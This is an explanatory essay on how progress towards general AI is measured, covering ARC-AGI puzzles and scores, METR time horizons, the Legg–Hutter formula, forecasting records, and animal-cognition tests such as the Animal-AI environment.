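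Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. Suppose two people who know equally little about a new board game each practise it for ten hours. By this definition, the one who plays better is more intelligent. If one of them had secretly practised for a year, the comparison would not show which was more intelligent. Chollet did not offer this as the one true definition, and a speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence consists entirely of learning efficiently.

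To control for prior knowledge, a tester has to decide what everyone may know at the start. Chollet took the answer from core knowledge theory, according to which infants start life with basic expectations about:

- objects, which hold together, go on existing and affect each other only by contact;
- agents, which pursue goals;
- small numbers, including simple addition and comparison;
- space, including distances, directions, insides and outsides.

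Psychologists also test animals for some of these expectations, such as the expectation that a hidden object still exists. The puzzles are meant to require only what is on this list, so they contain no words, arrows or facts about the world.

Chollet admitted that psychologists had not established exactly which expectations are innate, but a mistake in the list would have a limited effect on the test. If children turned out to learn about small numbers rather than being born with that knowledge, people could still solve the puzzles without special training. The theory mainly supports the claim that people and machines start with the same prior knowledge, which is doubtful anyway for a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

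### One puzzle, step by step

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Here is a version of a simple puzzle from the original set, with digits for the colours (0 is black, 2 red, 3 green, 4 yellow and 5 grey):

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
5 0 0     2 2 2      0 5 0     4 4 4      0 0 5     ? ? ?
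0 5 0  →  4 4 4      0 0 5  →  3 3 3      5 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 5     3 3 3      0 5 0     4 4 4      0 5 0     ? ? ?
```

Each output row is a single colour, with no grey cells. A row turns red if its grey cell is on the left, yellow if it is in the middle and green if it is on the right. Example 1 alone would also fit a rule based on row order, with red at the top, yellow in the middle and green at the bottom, but the top row in Example 2 turns yellow. The grey-cell rule fits all six rows, so the answer is a green row, then a red one, then a yellow one.

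Other rules fit as well. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a broader version of this puzzle in which rows can be wider and the colour depends on which third of the row contains the odd cell. Someone who has seen only three-cell rows has little reason to think of that rule. Beger and colleagues had models write programs for the rules behind ARC puzzles, and only about 3% of the programs worked on puzzles broadened in this way. ARC's designers count an answer as correct if it follows the rule they had in mind, which is usually the one people find natural. The benchmark therefore depends on human thinking in a second way that no theory describes.

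### From 3% to 95.8%

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, lasted about five years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best scores stayed around 34%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 76%. With much more computation, it reached 88%, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle.

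The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles often combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. In May, o3 scored 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores below 5% as noise. ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December. ARC Prize's *Results* puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November 2026.

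On average, 75% of human attempts at these puzzles succeeded. The Foundation describes the puzzles as fully solvable by humans, by which it means that at least two people solved each one.

In March 2026 the Foundation moved from still puzzles to small video games, which the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes in *ARC-AGI-3*. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions and has to work out what counts as winning. A system's score on a level is

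(*h*/*a*)²

where *h* is the number of moves a fairly good human player needed and *a* is the number the system took. If a person needed 10 moves and the system took 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has 1/15 of the weight and the last has 5/15.

The squaring and the weights can make a score much lower than the share of levels a system finishes. A system that finished every level in twice the human number of moves would score 25%. One that finished only the first level of each game, in five times the human number of moves, would score 0.27%. The four leading models the Foundation tested at launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

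| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

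The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November figures for the standard setup in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Fable leads on the standard setup and Astra on the adapted one, so even the ranking of the top two models depends on the setup.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves and can compress a long history. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% on the adapted one. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from what the model retains between moves rather than from difficulty working out the games.

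### Progress, a worn-out test, or both

These scores could have risen because AI systems got better at learning new things, or because developers got better at preparing them for ARC. The Foundation believes that developers of leading models had prepared them for the first two versions, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of this type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned the code.

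A system can also do well on ARC-AGI without being at all general. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a network that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers). GPT-3 had 175 billion.

One way to find out what a model has learned is to have it apply the same rule in different ways. Beger and colleagues had models write the rule as a program, sort correct examples from faulty ones, invent a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input. The five models, all from early 2026 or shortly before, solved 63% to 89% of ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of them. They passed all five on 1% to 8% of 50 newly written puzzles.

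These drops look worse than they are, because a model that passed each of five unrelated tests 80% of the time would pass all five only 33% of the time. Beger and colleagues checked this on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests again, and in 20.2% when given one kind of test five times. Most of these failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, which repeating a single test would also reveal. People make slips too, and Beger and colleagues did not measure how often people would pass all five tests.

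Another check is whether success carries over to a test that developers have had less chance to prepare for. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC Prize lists them at 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Different setups might explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it, since the adapted setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score by only 37 points. A score above 80% on ARC-AGI-2 is evidently a poor guide to how a model will handle an unfamiliar game.

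GPT-6 Astra's own success on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss. The Foundation keeps the scored games private and made them deliberately different from the public ones. On the adapted setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. (It was less efficient with money. The run cost about $315 per game, while the human players received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.)

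But counting moves measures only the experience a model gets inside a game. Chollet's definition also covers experience from training, and OpenAI could have trained Astra on many similar games. To settle this, OpenAI would have to disclose Astra's training data, or testers would have to try Astra on unfamiliar tasks in a format that no benchmark has used.

Both explanations are probably true. ARC-AGI-2 now barely separates the leading models, and training on similar puzzles probably raised their scores. But six months earlier, no model could do what Astra does in these games. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Such a claim would commit the first-step fallacy. The Foundation designs each new version around things that AI cannot yet do, so a low score shows that a gap remains, but a perfect score does not rule out gaps that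 the test doesn't cover.

Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else. The ARC Prize Foundation now argues that o3's jump on ARC-AGI-1 signalled the arrival of the reasoning models behind today's coding agents. This counts in the benchmark's favour, but it is only one case.

### Counting jobs

Using real work as the test avoids the problem of predicting real work from test scores. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, proposed this in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). In his employment test, a machine reaches human level when it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test involves no psychology, since employers already judge whether someone is doing a job well enough.

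The fraction can rise without any progress towards general intelligence. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and machines have since taken over most of what they did. If the test used a list of jobs from 1900, the tractor and the combine harvester would rank among the greatest advances in AI. Nilsson preferred a single system that people could teach to do one job after another. The test makes much more sense with that requirement, because it then tests for something close to the ability to acquire skills that Chollet wants to measure, on tasks that people care about.

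The test is also slow to register progress. In an economy with 100 jobs of 20 tasks each, a machine that could do 19 of the tasks in every job would score zero, because it could do 95% of the tasks but no complete job. One more improvement could raise its score to 100%. As with Goertzel and Wigmore's ten components, the score alone can't show how close the machine is.

Counting tasks instead would give earlier warning, but the result would still depend on what counts as doing a task. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), people used AI to assist with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but assistance is a much lower standard than Nilsson's. Todd also finds no large effect on employment by October 2026, although the best models had already passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 by then.

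### Timing tasks by how long people take

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays experienced professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It combines these times with a geometric mean, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

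METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ)

where *H* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and *b* determines how quickly success falls off with length. If *H* is 2 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an 8-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. None of this refers to how long the agent itself works, which is usually much less.

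METR's first results, reported in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months, or growing a little more than threefold a year. A review of the paper gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. According to *METR Time Horizons*, growth had risen to about tenfold a year by early 2026, which means doubling in under four months.

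METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6 with a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with one of 16 hours or more. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

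Near the top of the scale, the result also depends heavily on the statistical method. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 12 after correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older ones less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The mistake had therefore exaggerated the recent growth in horizons, although it did not affect the models' answers.

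METR acknowledges the measure's other limits. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time. The horizon also varies widely between fields.

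### A definition with no people in it

METR's measure has no theory of the mind, but people still supply its unit. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter removed people altogether. After comparing a number of psychologists' definitions, Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, summarised intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

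Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a guessing game or a model of the economy. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, at most 1. *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could produce. Each extra bit of *K* halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most, in line with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

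With invented numbers and only three environments, the calculation looks like this:

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Two buttons pay in turn | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The learner comes out well ahead even though it can't play chess. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, which would score very low because it could do only one complicated thing.

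Nobody can calculate the real total, because finding *K* requires knowing that no shorter program produces the same environment. Suppose a 50-bit program produces it, and a 40-bit program has been running for a week without producing anything. The shorter program might be about to produce the environment, or it might run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing *K* with a measure that also penalises slow programs, which makes the problem manageable but changes the definition.

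The total also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess might take 1 bit and the two button games 3 and 4 bits. The chess program would then score 0.52 and the learner 0.11, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent agents but do not prove it.

The greatest drawback for judging progress towards AGI is that nobody knows where people would fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how well a human would do in complex environments. Chollet suspects that people are much more specialised than they think. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but at finding the *longest* route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet concludes that a useful scale has to be centred on humans.

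Still, Legg and Hutter show that a theory of general intelligence need not be a theory of human cognition. That weakens the argument that evaluators need a theory of human cognition because people are the only undisputed example of general intelligence. But an evaluator can't use their formula to work out how far GPT-6.2 Astra is from general intelligence.

### How well people judged the pace

If people needed a theory of cognition to judge AI progress, we might expect forecasts made without one to be poor. In October 2026 Todd, who writes about AI, compared forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what had happened. Almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

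The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

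Forecasts did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 score on FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecast for OSWorld, a test of using a computer, was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

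A theory of the mind would not have corrected either of the two main mistakes Todd identifies. One was being unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. The other was treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny. That rise is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer.

Another problem with Todd's forecast about mathematics did involve an idea about thinking. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's success in mathematics. Gary Marcus, whose doubts about language models rest partly on a view of how the mind works, called a forecast by Schmidt "pure fantasy". In both cases, untested ideas about cognition made people's judgments worse. A well-tested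 theory might have improved them, but nobody had one.

Todd and most other forecasters were roughly right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, but they underestimated its test scores. They must therefore have expected a given score to bring more economic change than it did. Judging progress thus requires both predicting scores and knowing what they will mean outside the test.

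### Why a system succeeds, and where it will fail next

In METR's data, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew only the horizon would give it roughly even odds on all of them. Something other than length made GPT-5 succeed on some of these tasks and fail on others, and the time horizon doesn't show what it was.

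The ARC Prize Foundation found a similar split when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness, which is extra software that guides a model through a task. Without the harness, the model scored 0% on two games. With it, the model scored 97.1% on one and still 0% on the other. Nobody could have told from the original scores which game the model was close to solving.

Scores did not predict the next large improvement either. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, even with the standard setup. The Foundation had also wrongly expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could solve.

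The best clue to Astra's success came from its notes. ARC Prize found that it described each game in a compact, code-like notation, recording where the objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make in what order. All the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, which suits a player that writes down exact rules and plans from them. Astra might struggle with games in which chance plays a part or the goal is open-ended. Evaluators could try it on such games, a test suggested by its notes rather than by a theory of how people think.

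## The Animal-AI tests: animal cognition as a benchmark

Comparative cognition is the experimental study of mental abilities across animal species. Evaluators could read the notes that GPT-6 Astra left for them, but psychologists who study animals have to infer what their subjects know from behaviour alone. They have done this for more than a century without an agreed account of how any animal's mind works. Some AI researchers think these methods suit machines better than exams and IQ tests do.

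### Testing subjects that can't talk

A typical animal cognition test uses no words. The experimenter puts food somewhere and watches whether and how the animal gets it. Wordless tests also suit language models, because there is no question whose wording could reveal what is being tested.

Comparative psychologists also learned early to distrust impressive performances. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping answers with a hoof. But Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was responding to small movements that people made without realising it. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, compare Hans to image-recognition networks that name objects accurately until someone alters the picture in ways too slight for people to see.

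In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for such cases, now known as Morgan's canon, that researchers shouldn't explain a behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched the dog find the trick by accident, after putting its head through the railings in many of the wrong places, but a visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought that Tony understood latches.

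Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, list three principles behind experiments on animals. The animal must already have the basic abilities that the task takes for granted, such as walking and wanting food. Success must require the ability under investigation. The experimenter must rule out every other way of succeeding. For example, a rat that collects food from all eight arms of a maze without entering any arm twice may remember where it has been, or it may be avoiding its own scent. The experimenter has to remove the scent before crediting the rat with memory.

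Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, argue that most tests of AI lacked this kind of care. Researchers used chess, Go and video games, which nobody had designed to isolate a particular ability, and avoided apparent toy problems, even ones no AI could solve. Many animals can find their way around an unfamiliar place or keep track of food that has rolled out of sight, but AI systems of the time could do neither reliably. Crosby and Beyret wrote that after great progress on the hard problems "it is now time to tackle the easy ones", and they announced a contest based on tasks like these.

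Comparative psychologists often count only an animal's first encounter with a new problem. Beyret and colleagues showed why this matters for machines by training two agents (programs that act in an environment), one on small square mazes and the other among randomly placed walls. On new small square mazes, the first agent succeeded 99% of the time and the second 64%. On circular mazes, which neither had seen before, they succeeded 41% and 39% of the time, which showed that the first agent had mostly learned about one kind of maze.

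### The arena

The Animal-AI environment is a simulated square arena, 40 units on a side, in which a sphere one unit wide takes the place of the animal. The sphere can move forwards and backwards and turn, but it can't jump or grasp anything. The program that controls it receives the sphere's speed and a picture from its point of view. Green and yellow balls stand for food and earn points, while touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the test in failure. The score also falls over time. Test designers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes that the sphere can push, and they can switch off the lights, which turns the picture black.

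The testbed has 300 tasks in ten levels, and each task comes in three slightly different versions, making 900 configurations. At level 1 the agent only has to fetch food in an open arena. Level 2 adds choices between better and worse food, level 3 adds obstacles, and level 4 adds dangerous areas of floor. At level 5 the agent has to work out where food is by ruling out where it isn't. Level 6 repeats earlier tasks with unfamiliar colours and shapes, and level 7 repeats them with the lights going off. At level 8 food disappears behind objects, at level 9 the agent has to pick the larger amount, and at level 10 it has to move objects to reach the food. According to Beyret and colleagues, nematode worms can solve some of the easiest tasks, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees solve the hardest.

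### Finding food that has rolled out of sight

Object permanence is the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested for it with several tasks. In one, adapted from a set of tests for primates, food drops into one of three walled enclosures, or "cups". The agent has to climb the correct ramp to reach the food and can't climb back out, so it gets only one choice.

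A program could pass this test by going to where it last saw the food and searching from there, without representing the food as something that still exists.

A second task, based on an experiment with newly hatched chicks, exposes this shortcut. The food starts in the middle of the arena and rolls to one side while the agent cannot move. In some versions, the lights go out while the food is still equally far from both sides. When they come back on, the food is behind a wall and the place where the agent last saw it is empty. To find the food, the agent has to use the direction the food was rolling, or notice that only one wall is big enough to hide it.

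The chick task has its own shortcut, which is to go behind the biggest wall. That doesn't work in the cup task, because its walls are all the same width.

| Strategy | Three cups | Chick task with lights out |
|---|---|---|
| Go to where the food was last visible | Succeeds | Fails |
| Go behind the biggest wall | No better than guessing | Often succeeds |
| Keep track of the hidden food | Succeeds | Succeeds |

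Voudouris and colleagues also made versions of each task in which the food stays visible. An agent that fails these too may simply be bad at getting around. For comparison, they wrote a program with no memory at all, which heads for any food it can see, avoids red floor and goes around walls. They ran it alongside ten trained agents and 30 children aged 4 to 7. These are the percentages of tests passed:

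| | Cups, food visible | Cups, food hidden | Chick task, food visible | Chick task, food hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 47 | 61 | 71 | 68 |
| Program with no memory | 42 | 11 | 68 | 49 |
| Best trained agent on hidden food | 6 | 7 | 27 | 25 |
| Random movement | 13 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The program with no memory passed about half of the chick tests with hidden food, just by wandering around the walls until the food came into view. A score of 50% there would therefore be no evidence of object permanence. The trained agent did about equally well whether the food was visible or hidden, which might look like object permanence if the program with no memory hadn't beaten it in both cases. (The children seem to have done worse with the cups when they could see the food, but each of them played only one such task and the difference could be chance.)

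Passing both tasks would still be inconclusive, because a program could do so by searching where it last saw the food and, if nothing there could hide it, going behind the biggest wall. Each control rules out only the explanations that somebody has thought of, so someone would have to design a third task to rule out this one.

### The 2019 competition

Researchers first used the testbed in a 2019 contest, the Animal-AI Olympics, which attracted about 60 teams. Over four months, the teams could build any practice arenas from the standard objects. The organisers kept the tests secret and told each team only how many its agent had passed.

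The winning agent, Trrrrr, used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Its developer, Denys Makoviichuk, built practice arenas by hand, watched what the agent did wrong and adjusted the training. He also gave it a small reward for moving upwards, so it would look for ramps.

Crosby and colleagues report results by twelve types of task rather than by the ten levels. Here are eight of them, with the percentage of tests passed. The "simple rule" is a hand-written program that compares the colours in the left and right halves of its view and steers towards food. The averages include only the entrants that beat this program overall.

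| Type of task | Tests | Simple rule | Average entrant | Best entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 162 | 57 | 61 | 76 |
| Y-shaped mazes | 69 | 73 | 76 | 88 |
| Mazes with several arms | 54 | 7 | 31 | 52 |
| Going around a barrier | 45 | 0 | 18 | 31 |
| Support and gravity | 27 | 41 | 31 | 44 |
| Object permanence | 90 | 0 | 8 | 26 |
| Comparing amounts | 90 | 41 | 41 | 50 |
| Using tools | 126 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

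No single agent has all the best scores. The Animal-AI Olympics results page lists the Y-maze record as 61 of 69 tests, held by an entrant called cso, which did not win the contest.

The simple rule passed about 28% of the 900 tests, and the entrants in the table averaged about 35%. Most of what the entrants could do required little more than steering towards food.

The simple rule can't count, but it did as well as the average entrant at comparing amounts because it turns towards the side with more food colour, which is usually the side with more food. The best entrant scored only 50%, about what an agent would score if it reliably reached the food but chose between the two sides at random.

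On the tests of support and gravity, the average entrant did worse than the simple rule. Crosby and colleagues found that many agents did not react to food in the upper half of their view, probably because they had trained almost entirely with food on the ground. These agents failed the tests for a reason unrelated to gravity.

### Children play the same game

In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. Of the 107 children who started, 59 finished. After dropping children and agents that had trouble with the four simplest tasks, the researchers compared 52 children with 30 agents from the competition. The children earned 61% of the available points on average, and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well on the first two levels,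 and the children did better on the other eight.

The next table shows where the two best agents would rank among the children at each level. A typical child would be at the 50th percentile.

| Level | Trrrrr (winner) | ironbar (runner-up) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetching food | 46th | 97th |
| 2. Preferences | 72nd | 38th |
| 3. Obstacles | 4th | 12th |
| 4. Avoiding danger | 75th | 79th |
| 5. Spatial reasoning | 48th | 33rd |
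| 6. Unfamiliar colours and shapes | 18th | 1st |
| 7. Lights going off | 74th | 62nd |
| 8. Object permanence | 0th | 25th |
| 9. Comparing amounts | 11th | 11th |
| 10. Causal reasoning | 21st | 32nd |
| Overall | 22nd | 22nd |

Both agents scored at the 22nd percentile overall, but their strengths were quite different. Some of their high scores have mundane explanations. For example, with the lights off, the agents still received their exact speed as numbers, while the children had to read it from a display. Some of the failures are more informative. Both agents kept driving into a transparent wall when food was visible behind it.

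The comparison wasn't entirely fair to either side. The agents had trained in this arena, while the children had a two-minute video and some practice rounds. But the children had twice as long for each task and could learn as they went. The children's scores depended more on whether they often played video games with a joystick than on their age.

The children also did much worse than AI researchers had expected people to do. In 2019 Beyret and colleagues put human performance on the tests at close to 100%, but the children's average was below the average pass mark. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls exaggerating human ability in this way "anthropofabulation". At least six children solved each task, so none of the tasks was impossible.

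Two of the tasks at level 10 imitate a test in which an animal pulls a string to bring food closer. Human infants can do this at about 42 weeks, but most of the 6- to 10-year-olds failed the versions in the game. The sphere that the player controls can't pull anything, so the player has to push one end of a large hook while facing away from the food, or reverse into the hook. The children certainly understood pulling, so their low scores in "causal reasoning" must have been largely due to the controls.

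### Language models in the arena

In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks to three language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a still picture of the arena and wrote a short script, for instance to turn 90 degrees and go forward ten units. The software ran the script and returned a new picture. Each model had three attempts at every task, or twelve at each level.

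The models passed some of the tests at levels 1 and 2 but very few at higher levels. They did not outperform the ten best competition agents at any level, and the children did better than the models throughout. When Mecattaf and colleagues showed the models a worked example before the first three levels, GPT-4o did a little better and Gemini did slightly worse.

Steering may have caused many of these failures. The models often lined up almost correctly but went just past the food. They also saw nothing while turning, so a model that turned 180 degrees could miss food directly to its side. To save money, the researchers also stopped each attempt after 30 scripts, which hurt the models most on tasks with a lot of food to collect.

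Nobody seems to have published results for the leading models of 2025 or 2026 on the Animal-AI tests. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026, so the old failures are a poor guide to how these models would do.

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026), the nearest recent test, turns nine classic experiments with rats and mice into maps made of typed characters. The model isn't told the goal and has to infer it from the rewards it gets. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 86.7% of trials, compared with 78.9% for rodents, 68.0% for the best open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) and 38.0% for random moves.

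Bugaud did not test any rodents. The rodents' 78.9% is an estimate from published experiments with different procedures and ways of scoring, so Claude's higher score may not mean that it has overtaken rats and mice. Bugaud also showed each task to the models in three formats and counted only each model's best format for that task. With ten trials per format, a model with a true success rate of 80% in all three would get a reported score of about 90% on average. This could account for the whole gap between Claude and the rodents.

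One of the nine tasks is the Morris water maze, in which a rodent swims around a pool until it finds a platform under the surface. On later trials it has to remember where the platform is. In Bugaud's version the map contains a symbol for the platform, so a program that walks to any goal symbol succeeds every time. Bugaud says that a language model still needs spatial learning to use the symbol, but learning what a visible symbol means is a different problem from remembering where something invisible is.

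The radial maze is better evidence of improvement. A model has to visit the arms that contain food without going back to any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 always succeeded, compared with 10% for the best open-weight model and an estimated 70% for rodents. However, the models could write themselves notes of up to 500 characters, while a mouse can't list the arms it has visited. Whether using such notes counts as working memory is the same question Krakauer raised about testing models without their tools.

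Developers have also begun to train AI systems on object permanence directly. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) released a 300-question exam for systems that generate video, along with 1.5 million training examples. Both cover the same six families of tasks. A system that does well on the exam after training on the examples may therefore have learned something general about hidden objects, or only how to handle those six kinds of scene. A comparative psychologist would check which by testing the system on a kind of task it had not been trained on.

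### What the name of a test assumes

Building the Animal-AI tests didn't require explaining how people or crows think. In that sense, the tests need much less theory than Allen and Greaves or Veres would demand. But calling a task "object permanence" assumes that an animal can pass it only if it has something like a belief that hidden things still exist.

The idea of object permanence comes from Jean Piaget's work on infants. According to Lancaster University's *Object permanence*, Piaget thought that infants develop it between 9 and 24 months. More recent, disputed accounts put its onset at 3 or 4 months, or treat it as innate.

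This disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. Piaget checked whether infants searched for a hidden object with their hands. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon and two colleagues instead measured how long five-month-olds looked at a screen that seemed to swing through the space where a hidden box stood. The infants looked longer at this than at a possible movement, as if it surprised them. An infant that can't yet coordinate a search could fail Piaget's test but pass Baillargeon's. Deciding which result to believe requires a view about how knowledge leads to action.

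Psychologists made a similar mistake with dogs, as Voudouris and colleagues recount. In the standard test, the experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and early researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence. Later work showed that the container had distracted the dogs, and they did well on other tests. The early researchers had assumed that a dog would go to the treat if it knew where the treat was.

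One could avoid all this by dropping the name and reporting only that an agent found food behind a wall in 60% of new layouts. That would be enough to rank agents at finding food behind walls, but it would give little reason to expect the same agent, driving a car, to slow down for a child who has just run behind a parked van. Anyone who expects this is assuming that the two tasks draw on a common ability, the kind of relation Freiesleben wants researchers to write down and test.

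The ten levels also reflect human ideas about which tasks are hard. The children's results followed the designers' order closely, with a lower average score on the later level in 41 of the 45 possible pairs. The agents' results did so in only 31 pairs, which could easily be chance. In the study with children, Voudouris and colleagues call the levels "somewhat arbitrary and anthropocentric". An agent's progress from level 3 to level 4 therefore doesn't show that it has taken the next step towards general AI.

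### Motives, bodies and missing animals

A hungry rat wants food and already knows how to walk. A new AI agent has neither that motivation nor that skill, so it may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is named after. In one task at level 8, food drops into a hole and the agent has to go and find it. An agent called Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead. It may have lost track of the food, or it may have been responding to its training, in which Makoviichuk gave an extra reward for upward movement. The score is the same either way, but a researcher could find out the cause by removing the extra reward and retraining the agent, which is much easier than changing what a rat wants.

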